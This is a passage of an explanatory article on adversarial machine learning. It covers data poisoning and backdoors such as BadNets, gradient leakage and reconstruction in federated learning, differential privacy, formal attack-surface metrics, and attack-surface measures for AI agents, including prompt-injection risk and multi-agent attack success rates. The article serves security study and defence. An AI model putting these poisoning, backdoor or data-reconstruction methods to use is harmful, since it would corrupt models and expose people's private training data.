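# Attack surfaces, data poisoning and gradient leakage in machine learning: the formal models and their limits

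## How a model is trained, and where outsiders can reach it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some of these attacks happen while the program is still learning. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to change what the finished program does. In gradient leakage, an observer recovers private training data from gradients, the numerical corrections that the data produce during training. Both attacks need a point where an adversary can send data into the system or receive data from it. Researchers call the set of all such points the attack surface.

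The field's standard informal vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. They trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and they count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. They sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. These labels are descriptive and don't come with theorems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has information-theoretic security proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use,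 and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

### Gradient descent

Most machine-learning models are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, uses the notation h_θ(x) for such a function, where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. In a spam filter, x would be an email and h_θ(x) the probability that it is spam. Training is the search for values of θ that give good answers.

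The search needs a measure of error. The loss L(θ, xᵢ) is a number that grows as the model's output on training record i gets worse, and the loss on a whole dataset of N records is the average:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is a vector with one entry for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Since the loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, training consists of repeating one small step a great many times:

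θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the rule. It predicts θx for an input x, and its loss is the squared error (θx − y)², where y is the right answer. The gradient is 2x(θx − y). If θ starts at 1 and the only record is x = 2 and y = 6, the prediction is 2 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, the step takes θ to 1.8, which raises the prediction to 3.6 and lowers the loss from 16 to 5.76.

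Computing the full gradient at every step takes too long when there are millions of records. Developers instead draw a random batch B of records, average their gradients, and use the result as an estimate of the full gradient. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Developers usually train large models with refinements of SGD that rescale the step using past gradients, but the records still affect the model through the batch gradients.

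In the worked example, x and y moved the parameter only through the number −16. At any scale, data affect a model trained by gradient descent only through gradients. A planted record changes the model exactly as far as its gradients push the parameters. A private record leaves traces by the same route, and anyone who sees its gradient sees a quantity computed directly from that record. Poisoning and gradient leakage therefore both work through the gradient, but in opposite directions. In computer security terms, poisoning is an attack on integrity, carried out by writing data that changes the model, and gradient leakage is an attack on confidentiality, carried out by reading gradients to learn about the data. NIST notes that machine-learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality". The rule about gradients applies only inside the training loop. Developers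 also look at data when they design filters or decide when to stop training, and a planted record could in principle affect the model through those decisions.

### One model, from web crawl to chat window

Who can write and who can read depends on the stage of training. Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025, is a convenient example because Ai2 published nearly everything about it. The small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, are newer, but they are base models, which have not gone through the later training stages.

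Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes crawled web pages and many academic PDFs. They drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from it and pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion. Pre-training a language model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next token well. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other for long documents. The models were then fine-tuned, which means trained further on much smaller and more selective data. Fine-tuning used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, and its first version took about 56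 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors.

| Stage | Who can write | Who can read |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Anyone with a page or paper in the crawl | The developer; for Olmo 3, everyone, since the data are public |
| Pre-training | The developer's staff | The developer; for Olmo 3, everyone can download intermediate versions of the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Staff, and any contributors or raters who supply examples and judgements | The developer; for Olmo 3, everyone |
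| Release | Anyone who can download the weights can alter a copy and republish it | Everyone, if the weights are public; otherwise only the developer |
| Inference (answering users) | Users, and the authors of any documents the system retrieves | Users, who see the answers |

The stage in the first row is the most open to outsiders. Even an attacker who owned no page at the time of the crawl can plant material. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new material there before anyone downloads it. Ai2 removed duplicates from its data, which makes posting the same text a thousand times less effective. But it also repeated material it judged to be high quality, so a planted document that scored well could appear more than once.

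Fewer people contribute data to fine-tuning than to pre-training, and each has more influence because a single record is a larger share of the data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used for pre-training.

The table's right-hand column does not include gradients. During Olmo 3's training, they moved between processors inside one cluster, and outsiders saw only the resulting weights. With plain gradient descent, the difference between two published versions of the weights is the sum of all the steps between them, so readers get some gradient information, but it is combined across every batch. Users of a model offered only as an online service see far less, just its answers and perhaps some probabilities.

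Releasing a model also gives attackers a way to reach developers who build products on models they did not train. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which hidden behaviour planted in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning by the developer who adopted it.

### Kinds of poisoning

Papernot and colleagues observe that an attacker with unlimited control over the training data could make the learner compute any function. The interesting cases therefore set a poisoning budget, a cap on the number or fraction of records the attacker may change, and within that budget the attacker's aim is what matters.

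Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. In an early example from 2008, researchers attacked spam filters by writing spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. A filter trained on this spam began to throw away legitimate mail. NIST classifies this as an "availability" attack because it makes the filter unusable. Any routine accuracy test will detect the damage.

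Targeted poisoning is meant to change a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leave the rest unchanged. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a developer who does not know which inputs were targeted has little to look for. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

Backdoor poisoning changes a model's answers only when the input contains a trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced the idea, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class and classified other images normally. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other kinds of poisoning, because someone has to tamper with training and then supply the trigger at inference.

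Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, lasted less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam classifier. On VirusTotal, a service that pools judgements about suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware, which caused that family to be misclassified. All three systems kept training on whatever the public sent them, so attackers could keep submitting data and quickly see its effect. Attackers can't do this with a language model that trains once on a fixed crawl, so these incidents are weak evidence about how exposed such a model is.

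### Federated learning

Olmo 3's gradients stayed in the building, but in federated learning they have to leave the device that computes them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed this method for training models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting the material on a server. A server sends the current parameters to a selection of devices, called clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends back only the update. The server combines the updates and starts another round.

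The simpler version is FedSGD. Client k, which holds n_k of the n records in the round, computes the average gradient g_k over its own records, and the server takes one step with the weighted average of these:

θ ← θ − η Σₖ (n_k/n) g_k

The result is the same step that ordinary gradient descent would take on the pooled data. It is also slow, since every step costs a round of communication. In FedAvg, the more common version, each client takes several steps on its own before it reports, and sends the resulting parameters θ_k. The server averages them:

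θ ← Σₖ (n_k/n) θ_k

A client with 600 records that works in batches of 50 and goes through its data 20 times takes 240 steps before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with FedSGD, the special case in which each client takes one step on all its data at once.

The two versions differ a good deal in how easily an observer can recover the clients' data. Under FedSGD, each client sends a gradient. Sending parameters after a single step would be no safer, because an observer who knows the old parameters and the learning rate can compute the gradient as (θ_old − θ_new)/η. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, include a conversion of this kind in their account of leakage attacks. After 240 steps, the same calculation yields only the sum of 240 gradients, all but the first taken at parameters the observer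 never saw. This makes the data harder to recover, but the update can still leak information.

McMahan and colleagues argued that federated learning could limit the attack surface to the device alone, whereas central training exposes both the device and the cloud. They added that an update can never contain more information than the raw data. That is correct, but an update could still contain just as much. A footnote in the same paper notes that if the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explain that this happens because common network designs have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and the loss depends on that parameter only when the word appears in the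 text. Even a passive server that follows the protocol can read these words directly from the update, so the server is also part of the attack surface. So is the client, since a hostile client can ignore its data and send any update it likes, which NIST calls model poisoning.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the server can learn that someone in the group typed a certain word but not who, even if up to a third of the clients drop out midway.

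### Differential privacy

The total still depends on the data, and so does the finished model. Differential privacy is a way to limit how much either can depend on any one record. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as an entire training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

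Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

At ε = 0.1, one record's presence can raise the probability of any outcome by up to about 11 per cent, and at ε = 1 by up to a factor of about 2.7. The term δ allows for a small chance that the bound fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping δ below one over the number of records. The inequality limits the influence of any record, whoever wrote it, so it is relevant to poisoning as well as leakage.

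Abadi and colleagues also supplied DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network under this definition. It adds clipping and noise to the ordinary training step. The procedure computes each record's gradient separately and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size before taking the step. After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, and noise on the scale of C masks a change of that size. DP-SGD doesn't use the simpler method of adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because nobody has a tight account of how those parameters depend on a given record, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

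Every training step adds to the privacy loss, and the bound on the total depends partly on the method used to add up the steps. For 10,000 steps with one per cent of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues proved a bound of ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same procedure and noise.

Noise reduces accuracy, so practitioners often accept a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. That release consists of statistics, not a trained model, but the same arithmetic applies. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the bound rules out very little. The actual leakage may be far smaller than the bound allows. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by experiment, for instance by planting artificial records in the training data and testing how easily an attacker can detect them.

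## The attack surface as a set of entry and exit points

The table of who could write to and read from Olmo 3 does not let us compare how exposed two systems are. Michael Howard of Microsoft proposed such a measure for Windows in 2003. He listed "attack vectors", features that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. He weighted each by how likely attackers were to use it, so a service with full system privileges weighed more than one running as an ordinary user. He then added the weights of every instance to get the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

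Howard, Pincus and Wing applied the method to seven versions of Windows, using twenty attack vectors. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which was consistent with the versions' relative susceptibility to worms such as Code Red and Nimda. When Pratyusa Manadhata and Wing tried to repeat the exercise on Linux, they drew up fourteen attack vectors from public security bulletins but had no basis for assigning weights, so they counted every instance equally. The Windows figures had depended on experts who knew which features mattered and by how much.

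### A system and its environment

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the expert's list with a definition. It describes a program as an I/O automaton, with a set of states, some of them starting states, and a set of actions that move the program from one state to another. Each action is an input, output or internal action. Each method (a callable piece of the program's code) is an action with a precondition, which must hold before the method can run, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards.

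The program s runs in an environment E = ⟨U, D, T⟩. U is the user, who is also the adversary, D is a store of data such as files and cookies, and T is the set of all other systems. Like s, these are automata, and they interact with s through actions that share a name. When the user performs the output action "log in", the server simultaneously performs the input action "log in", and data pass from the user to the server.

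A direct entry point is an input action of s that is also an output action of U, D or a system in T. An indirect entry point is an internal action that receives data from another entry point. Formally, m is an indirect entry point if some entry point m₁ satisfies

m₁.post ⇒ m.pre

and some data item appears in both conditions. On a web server, the method that accepts a password is a direct entry point, and the authentication method to which it hands the password is an indirect one. The definition is recursive, so it follows the data however many methods they pass through. Exit points are the mirror image: a direct exit point is an output action that something in the environment takes as input, and an indirect exit point supplies data to another exit point.

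Attackers also need a way to connect, so the model includes channels such as sockets. Its last ingredient is the untrusted data item, a lasting item such as a file that both the system and the user can see, and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. The attack surface of s is the triple

⟨M, C, I⟩

where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains B's and at least one contains something more. If each system has a method that the other lacks, neither surface is larger.

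### Why a larger surface admits more attacks

A schedule is the sequence of actions in one run of the system together with its environment. Manadhata and Wing count a schedule as a potential attack on s if it includes at least one input or output action of s. Their main theorem is that if A has a larger attack surface than B in the same environment, and their other resources are equal, then

attacks(A) ⊋ attacks(B)

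In words, every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has some that B does not.

The proof considers a system A that is B with one extra method, m. The addition removes nothing, so A can do everything B can, and every attack on B also works on A. The proof must then find an attack that only A allows. If m is a direct entry point, something in the environment has a matching action, and the model assumes that every action can run in at least one reachable state. Some run of A therefore includes m, and no run of B can. If m is an indirect entry point, the new attack is a run in which m follows the entry point that feeds it. Exit points work the same way. An extra channel reduces to the case of an extra method because every channel appears in the precondition of some direct entry or exit point, and a system without the channel can never run that method. The argument for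 an extra data item is similar.

The result is weaker than it may sound because it establishes containment, not a higher count. Manadhata and Wing describe it as a larger number of attacks, but a system that can repeat an action already has infinitely many schedules. The term "potential attack" is also so broad that it includes an ordinary login, because a login contains an input action.

### From sets to numbers

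Containment can't rank two programs with different code. For that, Manadhata and Wing give each resource a damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker can do with the resource divided by the effort of getting access to it. They estimate a method's damage potential from its privilege, a channel's from its protocol, and a data item's from its type, since a file can hold executable code and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker needs. The measurement is a triple of sums:

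⟨Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d)⟩

Here der is the ratio, and the sums run over M, C and I.

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, measured the attack surfaces of two file-transfer (FTP) servers and two mail (IMAP) servers, each with 26,000 to 34,000 lines of relevant C code.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
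| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

ProFTPD scores better than Wu-FTPD on methods and slightly worse on data, so the choice between them depends on whether an administrator worries more about intruders gaining privileges or about the stored files. ProFTPD's developers wrote it from the ground up, and neither server's attack surface contains the other's, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

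These figures also omit indirect entry and exit points, which the definition includes. Manadhata and colleagues found the direct ones by searching the code for calls to standard input and output functions, but they could not find a tool that traced the indirect ones.

The evidence for the metric is mixed. Most of the 20 Linux administrators surveyed agreed with using methods, channels and data as dimensions, but their answers on protocols and data types were not statistically significant. In 110 Microsoft security bulletins, all six attributes behind the ratios correlated with flaw severity in the expected direction, but Manadhata and colleagues had not validated the server scores. Manadhata and Wing later reported that most security patches in open-source programs such as Firefox lowered the measurement. This is a reasonable check, but a weaker test than comparing scores with real attacks.

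### An illustration: a federated training service

Take an invented service that trains a model by federated learning with a few enrolled clients. Its surface might be:

- M: `receive_update` (direct entry point), `average_updates` (internal, and both an indirect entry point and an indirect exit point), `send_model` and `save_model` (direct exit points)
- C: the connection to enrolled clients
- I: a file of the model's weights, which `save_model` writes and anyone can download

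The operator now adds a web form that lets anyone submit training examples. M gains `accept_upload`, a direct entry point, and `train_on_upload`, an indirect one. C gains the form's connection. I stays the same if the service keeps the uploads only in memory. The new surface is larger, so by the theorem every attack on the old service remains possible and new ones appear, such as the schedule `accept_upload`, `train_on_upload`, `send_model`.

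The theorem does not establish how harmful the new schedules are, because a schedule lists actions but omits the states, which contain the data values. An honest upload and a poisoned one can therefore produce the same schedule. The theorem also does not apply if the operator replaces the client connection with the form, because each version then has a channel that the other lacks.

The ratios allow a comparison only after someone has chosen the numbers. A hostile client can send any update, while a hostile uploader can only supply records, so suppose the operator gives `receive_update` a damage potential of 10 and `accept_upload` a damage potential of 2. Enrolling as a client takes more effort than filling in a form. If the operator sets the efforts at 5 and 1, both methods score 2. If the operator sets them at 2 and 1, `receive_update` scores 5 and `accept_upload` still scores 2. Manadhata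 and Wing hold that their approach needs no security expert, but they accept that the exact values are subjective and that nobody can automate the choice, so some of Howard's difficulty remains.

### Objections within ordinary software

Manadhata and Wing leave the attacker's skill and resources out of the model so that developers can measure a design without guessing who will attack it. A service therefore has the same attack surface whether the attacker is an amateur or an intelligence agency. They acknowledge that the model can't represent side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing.

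Conventional risk analysis calculates the risk from a set of events by multiplying each event's probability by its consequence and adding the results. For an attack surface, the corresponding probability is the chance that a method contains an exploitable flaw. Nobody can estimate that reliably, so Manadhata and Wing make another simplification and set it to 1 for every method, reasoning that a method with no known flaw may turn out to have one.

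When every probability equals 1, the sum can give odd rankings. In Manadhata and Wing's own example, a system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores 1,000 and a system with a single entry point of ratio 999 scores 999, although the system with 1,000 minor entry points is intuitively safer. They reply that the metric is for comparing similar systems, such as versions of one program or rival FTP servers, where such extremes should not arise.

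A different formula for the total would change this ranking. In *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, Heumann, Keller and Türpe describe a web application by a vector of 22 components and take its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. For the 1,000 small entry points, this gives about 32, far below 999. But Heumann and colleagues also chose their weights by judgement, and recommended that later versions use empirically validated ones.

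### When the system learns

In ordinary software, a reviewer can use the list of indirect entry points to find the code that handles outsiders' data. Training makes that list much less selective, because one gradient step on an uploaded record can change every entry of the parameter vector θ. In the invented service, θ appears in the postcondition of `train_on_upload`, so any internal method that can run next and reads θ is an indirect entry point. The recursion continues to everything that uses the model, and M then contains nearly the whole service. A measurement of direct entry points alone, like the one for the FTP servers, would include `accept_upload` but omit the indirect entry points that training creates.

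The assumption that attacks exploit flaws also fails for poisoning. A patch can remove the programming error behind a buffer overflow, but poisoning works through a training method that does what its developers intended, so fixing every bug in the code would not stop it. Similarly, *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, manipulate the model's behaviour and are hard to classify as technical vulnerabilities. For the same reason, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes defining a successful attack by the operational objective it violates.

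Privilege is also a poor guide to the damage from gradient leakage. Suppose the system s is now a phone taking part in federated learning, and the adversary is the server. The method that sends the gradient is a direct exit point, but it may run with very low privilege on the phone and so get a low damage score. The harm depends instead on how much of the owner's data the server can reconstruct.

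Restricting the metric to similar systems answers part of this. The proof of the theorem does not depend on whether a system learns, so closing a public upload form still removes every schedule that uses it. But even among similar systems, the metric is a poor measure of leakage. A service that uses FedSGD and one that uses FedAvg can have identical methods, channels and data items, and therefore identical scores, although an observer can recover data much more easily from a single gradient than from the combined result of 240 steps. Adding the clipping and noise of DP-SGD to an existing training method would not change the score either.

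### Recent attempts on AI systems

Most recent attempts to measure the attack surface of AI systems concern agents, language models that can run commands and use other software. The closest to Manadhata and Wing's sum comes from Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*. OpenClaw is an agent system that people run on their own computers. For n points of exposure, they define the attack surface as

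𝒜 = Σᵢ Pᵢ · Iᵢ · γᵢ · λᵢ

Pᵢ is the measured probability that an attack on point i succeeds, Iᵢ is the share of the system the attack reaches, γᵢ is the gain in privilege, and λᵢ is how long the exposure lasts. The formula drops the assumption that every point is exploitable, and it specifies an attacker by network reach, control over messages, influence over add-ons and access to the machine. But it still has the weakness of a sum, because many minor exposures can outscore a severe one. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so a single exposure can contribute at most 1, while 1,000 exposures worth 0.002 each contribute 2.

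Their experiments show that exposure also depends on how a system combines its agents' proposals. Attacks on one agent succeeded in 24 per cent of 800 trials. When the system had seven agents and acted if any of them proposed an action, attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time. That is close to the 85 per cent expected if each agent fails independently, 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷. Under a majority rule, an attacker would have to compromise several agents at once, but the list of entry points could be the same under both rules.

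Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, measured exposure across a market of 6,309 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install for their agents. They recorded separately what each skill could do and whether it appeared malicious. About 70 per cent had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, while 5.4 per cent received a suspicious or malicious verdict. Among the skills with high or critical exposure, four in five had a benign verdict. This supports Manadhata and Wing's view that exposure and flaws are separate properties and need to be measured separately. The capability labels are less exact than Manadhata and Wing's sets of methods, because Pandey and colleagues used language models to infer them from the files. When they scanned 89 skills again, only 84 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same.

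Howard's problem of weights also arises for agents. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface as the number of risky tools visible to it at each step. It adds a weighted version because a plain count gives transferring money the same weight as editing a calendar event.

Other work defines the attack surface by the attacks themselves rather than the points of entry. *SecureCAI* (2026) defines it as the set of adversarial changes to an input that alter the model's behaviour, and measures its size by the success rate over a chosen distribution of attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses the set of attacks that a defended system currently admits, which can grow as longer interactions become possible. These definitions suit a learned model better, because two models with the same interface can respond very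 differently to the same input. However, nobody can determine such a set from the design alone, and a success rate covers only the attacks that the testers thought to include.

Manadhata and Wing avoided assumptions about attackers. They rejected attack trees, which diagram the routes to an attacker's goal, partly because drawing one requires knowing that goal. Recent AI risk assessments rely on such assumptions again. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to estimate how likely an injected instruction is to harm particular assets in an OpenClaw deployment. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) has the owner of a machine-learning system choose a specific threat actor, such as an employee or a customer, then combines the feasibility and impact of each attack with success rates from published experiments. The scores from both methods rank risks for one deployment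 but don't prove anything about what an attacker can achieve. Such a proof requires a formal statement of the attacker's powers.

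## The attack surface as a game between an adversary and a system

Cryptographers define an attacker's powers as a game. A challenger runs the system according to a fixed script, which specifies what the adversary sees, what it may choose and what counts as a win. Some steps are random, so each adversary wins with a certain probability. Proving the system secure means proving that no adversary can win much more often than it would by guessing. Entry and exit points are the steps where the adversary gives something to the challenger or receives something from it. Unlike a schedule of actions, a game also includes the data values, so it can represent the difference between a poisoned upload and an honest one.

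### The membership inference game

Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of infected patients. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set then knows that person's diagnosis. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2023) takes its running example from earlier work by Yeom and colleagues. In that example, 𝒟 is the distribution of records, n the size of the training set and T the training algorithm.

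1. S ~ 𝒟ⁿ. The challenger draws a training set S of n records at random.
2. b ~ {0, 1}. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result b secret.
3. If b = 0, z ~ S. If b = 1, z ~ 𝒟. The challenger picks a record z, either from the training set or afresh from the distribution.
4. θ ← T(S). The challenger trains the model.
5. b̃ ← A(T, 𝒟, n, θ, z). The adversary A receives everything in the brackets and outputs a guess b̃.

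The adversary wins if b̃ = b. A coin-flipper wins half the time, so the raw success rate needs a correction. Let G be the success rate of an adversary who uses only prior knowledge and never sees the model. The advantage is

Adv(A) = (Pr[A wins] − G) / (1 − G)

which is 0 for an adversary who gains nothing from the model and 1 for one who always wins. If 90 per cent of people share some attribute, guessing the common value succeeds 90 per cent of the time and has no advantage. An attack that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

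In the membership game, G = 1/2, so the advantage is 2 Pr[A wins] − 1. Cryptographers often write this as a difference between two rates, and *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage* (2025) proves that the two forms are equal. Let t be the rate at which the adversary answers "member" when z is a member, and f the rate at which it does so when z is not. Then Pr[A wins] = ½t + ½(1 − f), so the advantage is t − f.

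Advantage is an average, so it can hide serious harm. An attack that identifies one member in a hundred and never mistakes a non-member for a member has an advantage of only 0.01. Some researchers therefore report how many members an attack finds at a very low rate of false alarms. Salem and colleagues keep advantage as their main measure, partly because it is directly linked to differential privacy.

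### The parts of a game

Salem and colleagues describe each game by the adversary's goal, how the data and the challenge are chosen, the adversary's access, and the measure of success. They identify five goals. Four are membership inference, filling in a missing attribute of a known record, reconstructing a whole record, and inferring a property of the training distribution, such as the share of women in it. In the fifth, which expresses differential privacy as a game, the adversary chooses two datasets that differ in one record, sees a model trained on one of them, and tries to tell which one was used.

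The game measures the risk to an average person if the challenger draws the challenge record at random, and the worst case, including people whose records are unusual, if the adversary picks it. If the challenge is fixed, its description must not reveal the answer, because an adversary with that answer built in would win without looking at anything.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) defines several games that differ in what the challenger redraws for each trial. One game uses a new dataset, model and record every time. Others fix the model, the record, or both the dataset and the record. A company auditing a model it has already released needs the fixed-model game, while a person worried about their own record needs the fixed-record game. Success rates from these two games aren't comparable, even when the attacks look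 similar.

The adversary's access is simple to specify. A white-box adversary receives the model parameters θ, while a black-box adversary can only query the model, possibly with a limit of N queries. Most privacy games do not limit the adversary's computing power.

### Reconstruction from a model or a gradient

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined reconstruction for an adversary who knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. The challenger draws the missing record z from a distribution π, which represents what the adversary already believes about it, and trains on z together with the known records S₋. The attack R turns the resulting model into a guess, and a function ℓ measures the guess's error. A training procedure M is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every S₋ and every R,

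Pr[ℓ(z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ, where z ~ π and θ ← M(S₋ ∪ {z})

In words, no attack gets within η of the missing record with probability above γ. Protection is stronger when η is large and γ is small, because even rough reconstructions are then unlikely. γ can't be lower than the success probability of the best attack that ignores the model, which Balle and colleagues call κ. If the record is a random four-digit PIN and only an exact match counts, κ is 1 in 10,000, and no training method can bring γ below that.

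The choice of ℓ and η is a matter of policy. For example, a photograph with a blurred background and a legible licence plate may count as a full breach even if most of its pixels are wrong. Balle and colleagues concede that their adversary is unrealistic, but they chose it because a defence that works against it also works against anyone who knows less.

The same definition covers gradients. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, point out that the output of M need not be the final model and can be the list of gradients (g₁, …, g_T) from all T training steps. For one round of FedSGD with a client who holds n records, the game is:

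1. z ~ π. The challenger draws the unknown record.
2. g ← (1/n) [Σ ∇L(θ, x) + ∇L(θ, z)], summing over the records x in S₋. The client computes its gradient.
3. ẑ ← R(g, θ, S₋). The adversary, here the server, outputs a reconstruction.

The adversary wins if ℓ(z, ẑ) ≤ η. It knows S₋ and θ, so it can compute the other records' gradients, subtract them from n·g and obtain ∇L(θ, z) exactly. Averaging over a batch therefore does not protect against an informed adversary, and only noise or some other change to the gradient can help. Hayes and colleagues applied this kind of subtraction to the noisy gradients of DP-SGD. Where the privacy guarantee was weak, their attack's reconstruction error was orders of magnitude lower than that of an attack that used only the final model.

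A real server usually knows none of the client's records, so in a more realistic game the challenger draws the whole batch and the server must return a set of records. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) ignores the order of the set when scoring an attack, because a batch gradient is a sum and doesn't depend on it. To model an active server, the game adds a step in which the adversary chooses the model before the client computes anything. *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models* (2024) includes this step in a membership game, where the server designs the model if the protocol allows it, receives the client's gradient and guesses whether a target record was in the client's data.

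A game is a sequential program, so it suits one round with one client, which is a simple sequence of steps. A full federated run has many clients acting at once, and Salem and colleagues warn that games do not readily fit such systems. Cryptographers use other formalisms for protocols with many parties, but it is an open question whether these would work for federated learning.

### Which risks imply which

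Proofs that a system resists an attack are rare in this literature, so it helps to carry one over from one game to another. The tool is a reduction. Game G₁ reduces to game G₂ if there is a constant c > 0 such that every adversary A against G₂ yields an adversary B against G₁ with

Adv_G₁(B) ≥ c · Adv_G₂(A)

Anyone who can win G₂ can then also win G₁. So if no adversary has an advantage above p in G₁, none has an advantage above p/c in G₂. If c is so small that p/c exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

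For example, an adversary who can reconstruct records can also tell two datasets apart. The adversary reconstructs the record that differs and picks whichever of the two candidates is closer to the reconstruction. The argument requires that reconstruction succeeds at least half the time and that the candidates usually lie far enough apart. Salem and colleagues worked out the relation between every pair of the five goals.

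| A bound on this risk | also bounds | but in general not |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing two datasets | Membership, attribute inference, reconstruction | Property inference |
| Reconstruction | Membership and attribute inference, weakened by a factor that grows with the number of possible records | Distinguishing, property inference |
| Membership | Attribute inference | Reconstruction, distinguishing, property inference |
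| Attribute inference | Membership, weakened by the number of values the attribute can take | Reconstruction, distinguishing, property inference |
| Property inference | None of the others | All of the others |

Resistance to membership inference does not imply resistance to reconstruction, even though a whole record contains more information than one bit, because the two adversaries start with different knowledge. Suppose each record is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is the sum of all n records. A membership adversary who sees the sum and one record has an advantage of at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records. The reconstruction adversary knows the other n − 1 records and subtracts them from the sum to find the last one, just as the informed server does with a batch gradient.

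The same sum also separates property inference from the rest. Dividing it by n gives an estimate of the share of ones in the population, which improves as n grows. Adding a fixed amount of noise makes the sum differentially private but barely affects the estimate when n is large. Salem and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks trained with DP-SGD still revealed properties of their training distribution.

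Distinguishing is the most useful game to bound, because differential privacy does so directly. For an (ε, δ)-differentially private training algorithm, every distinguisher satisfies
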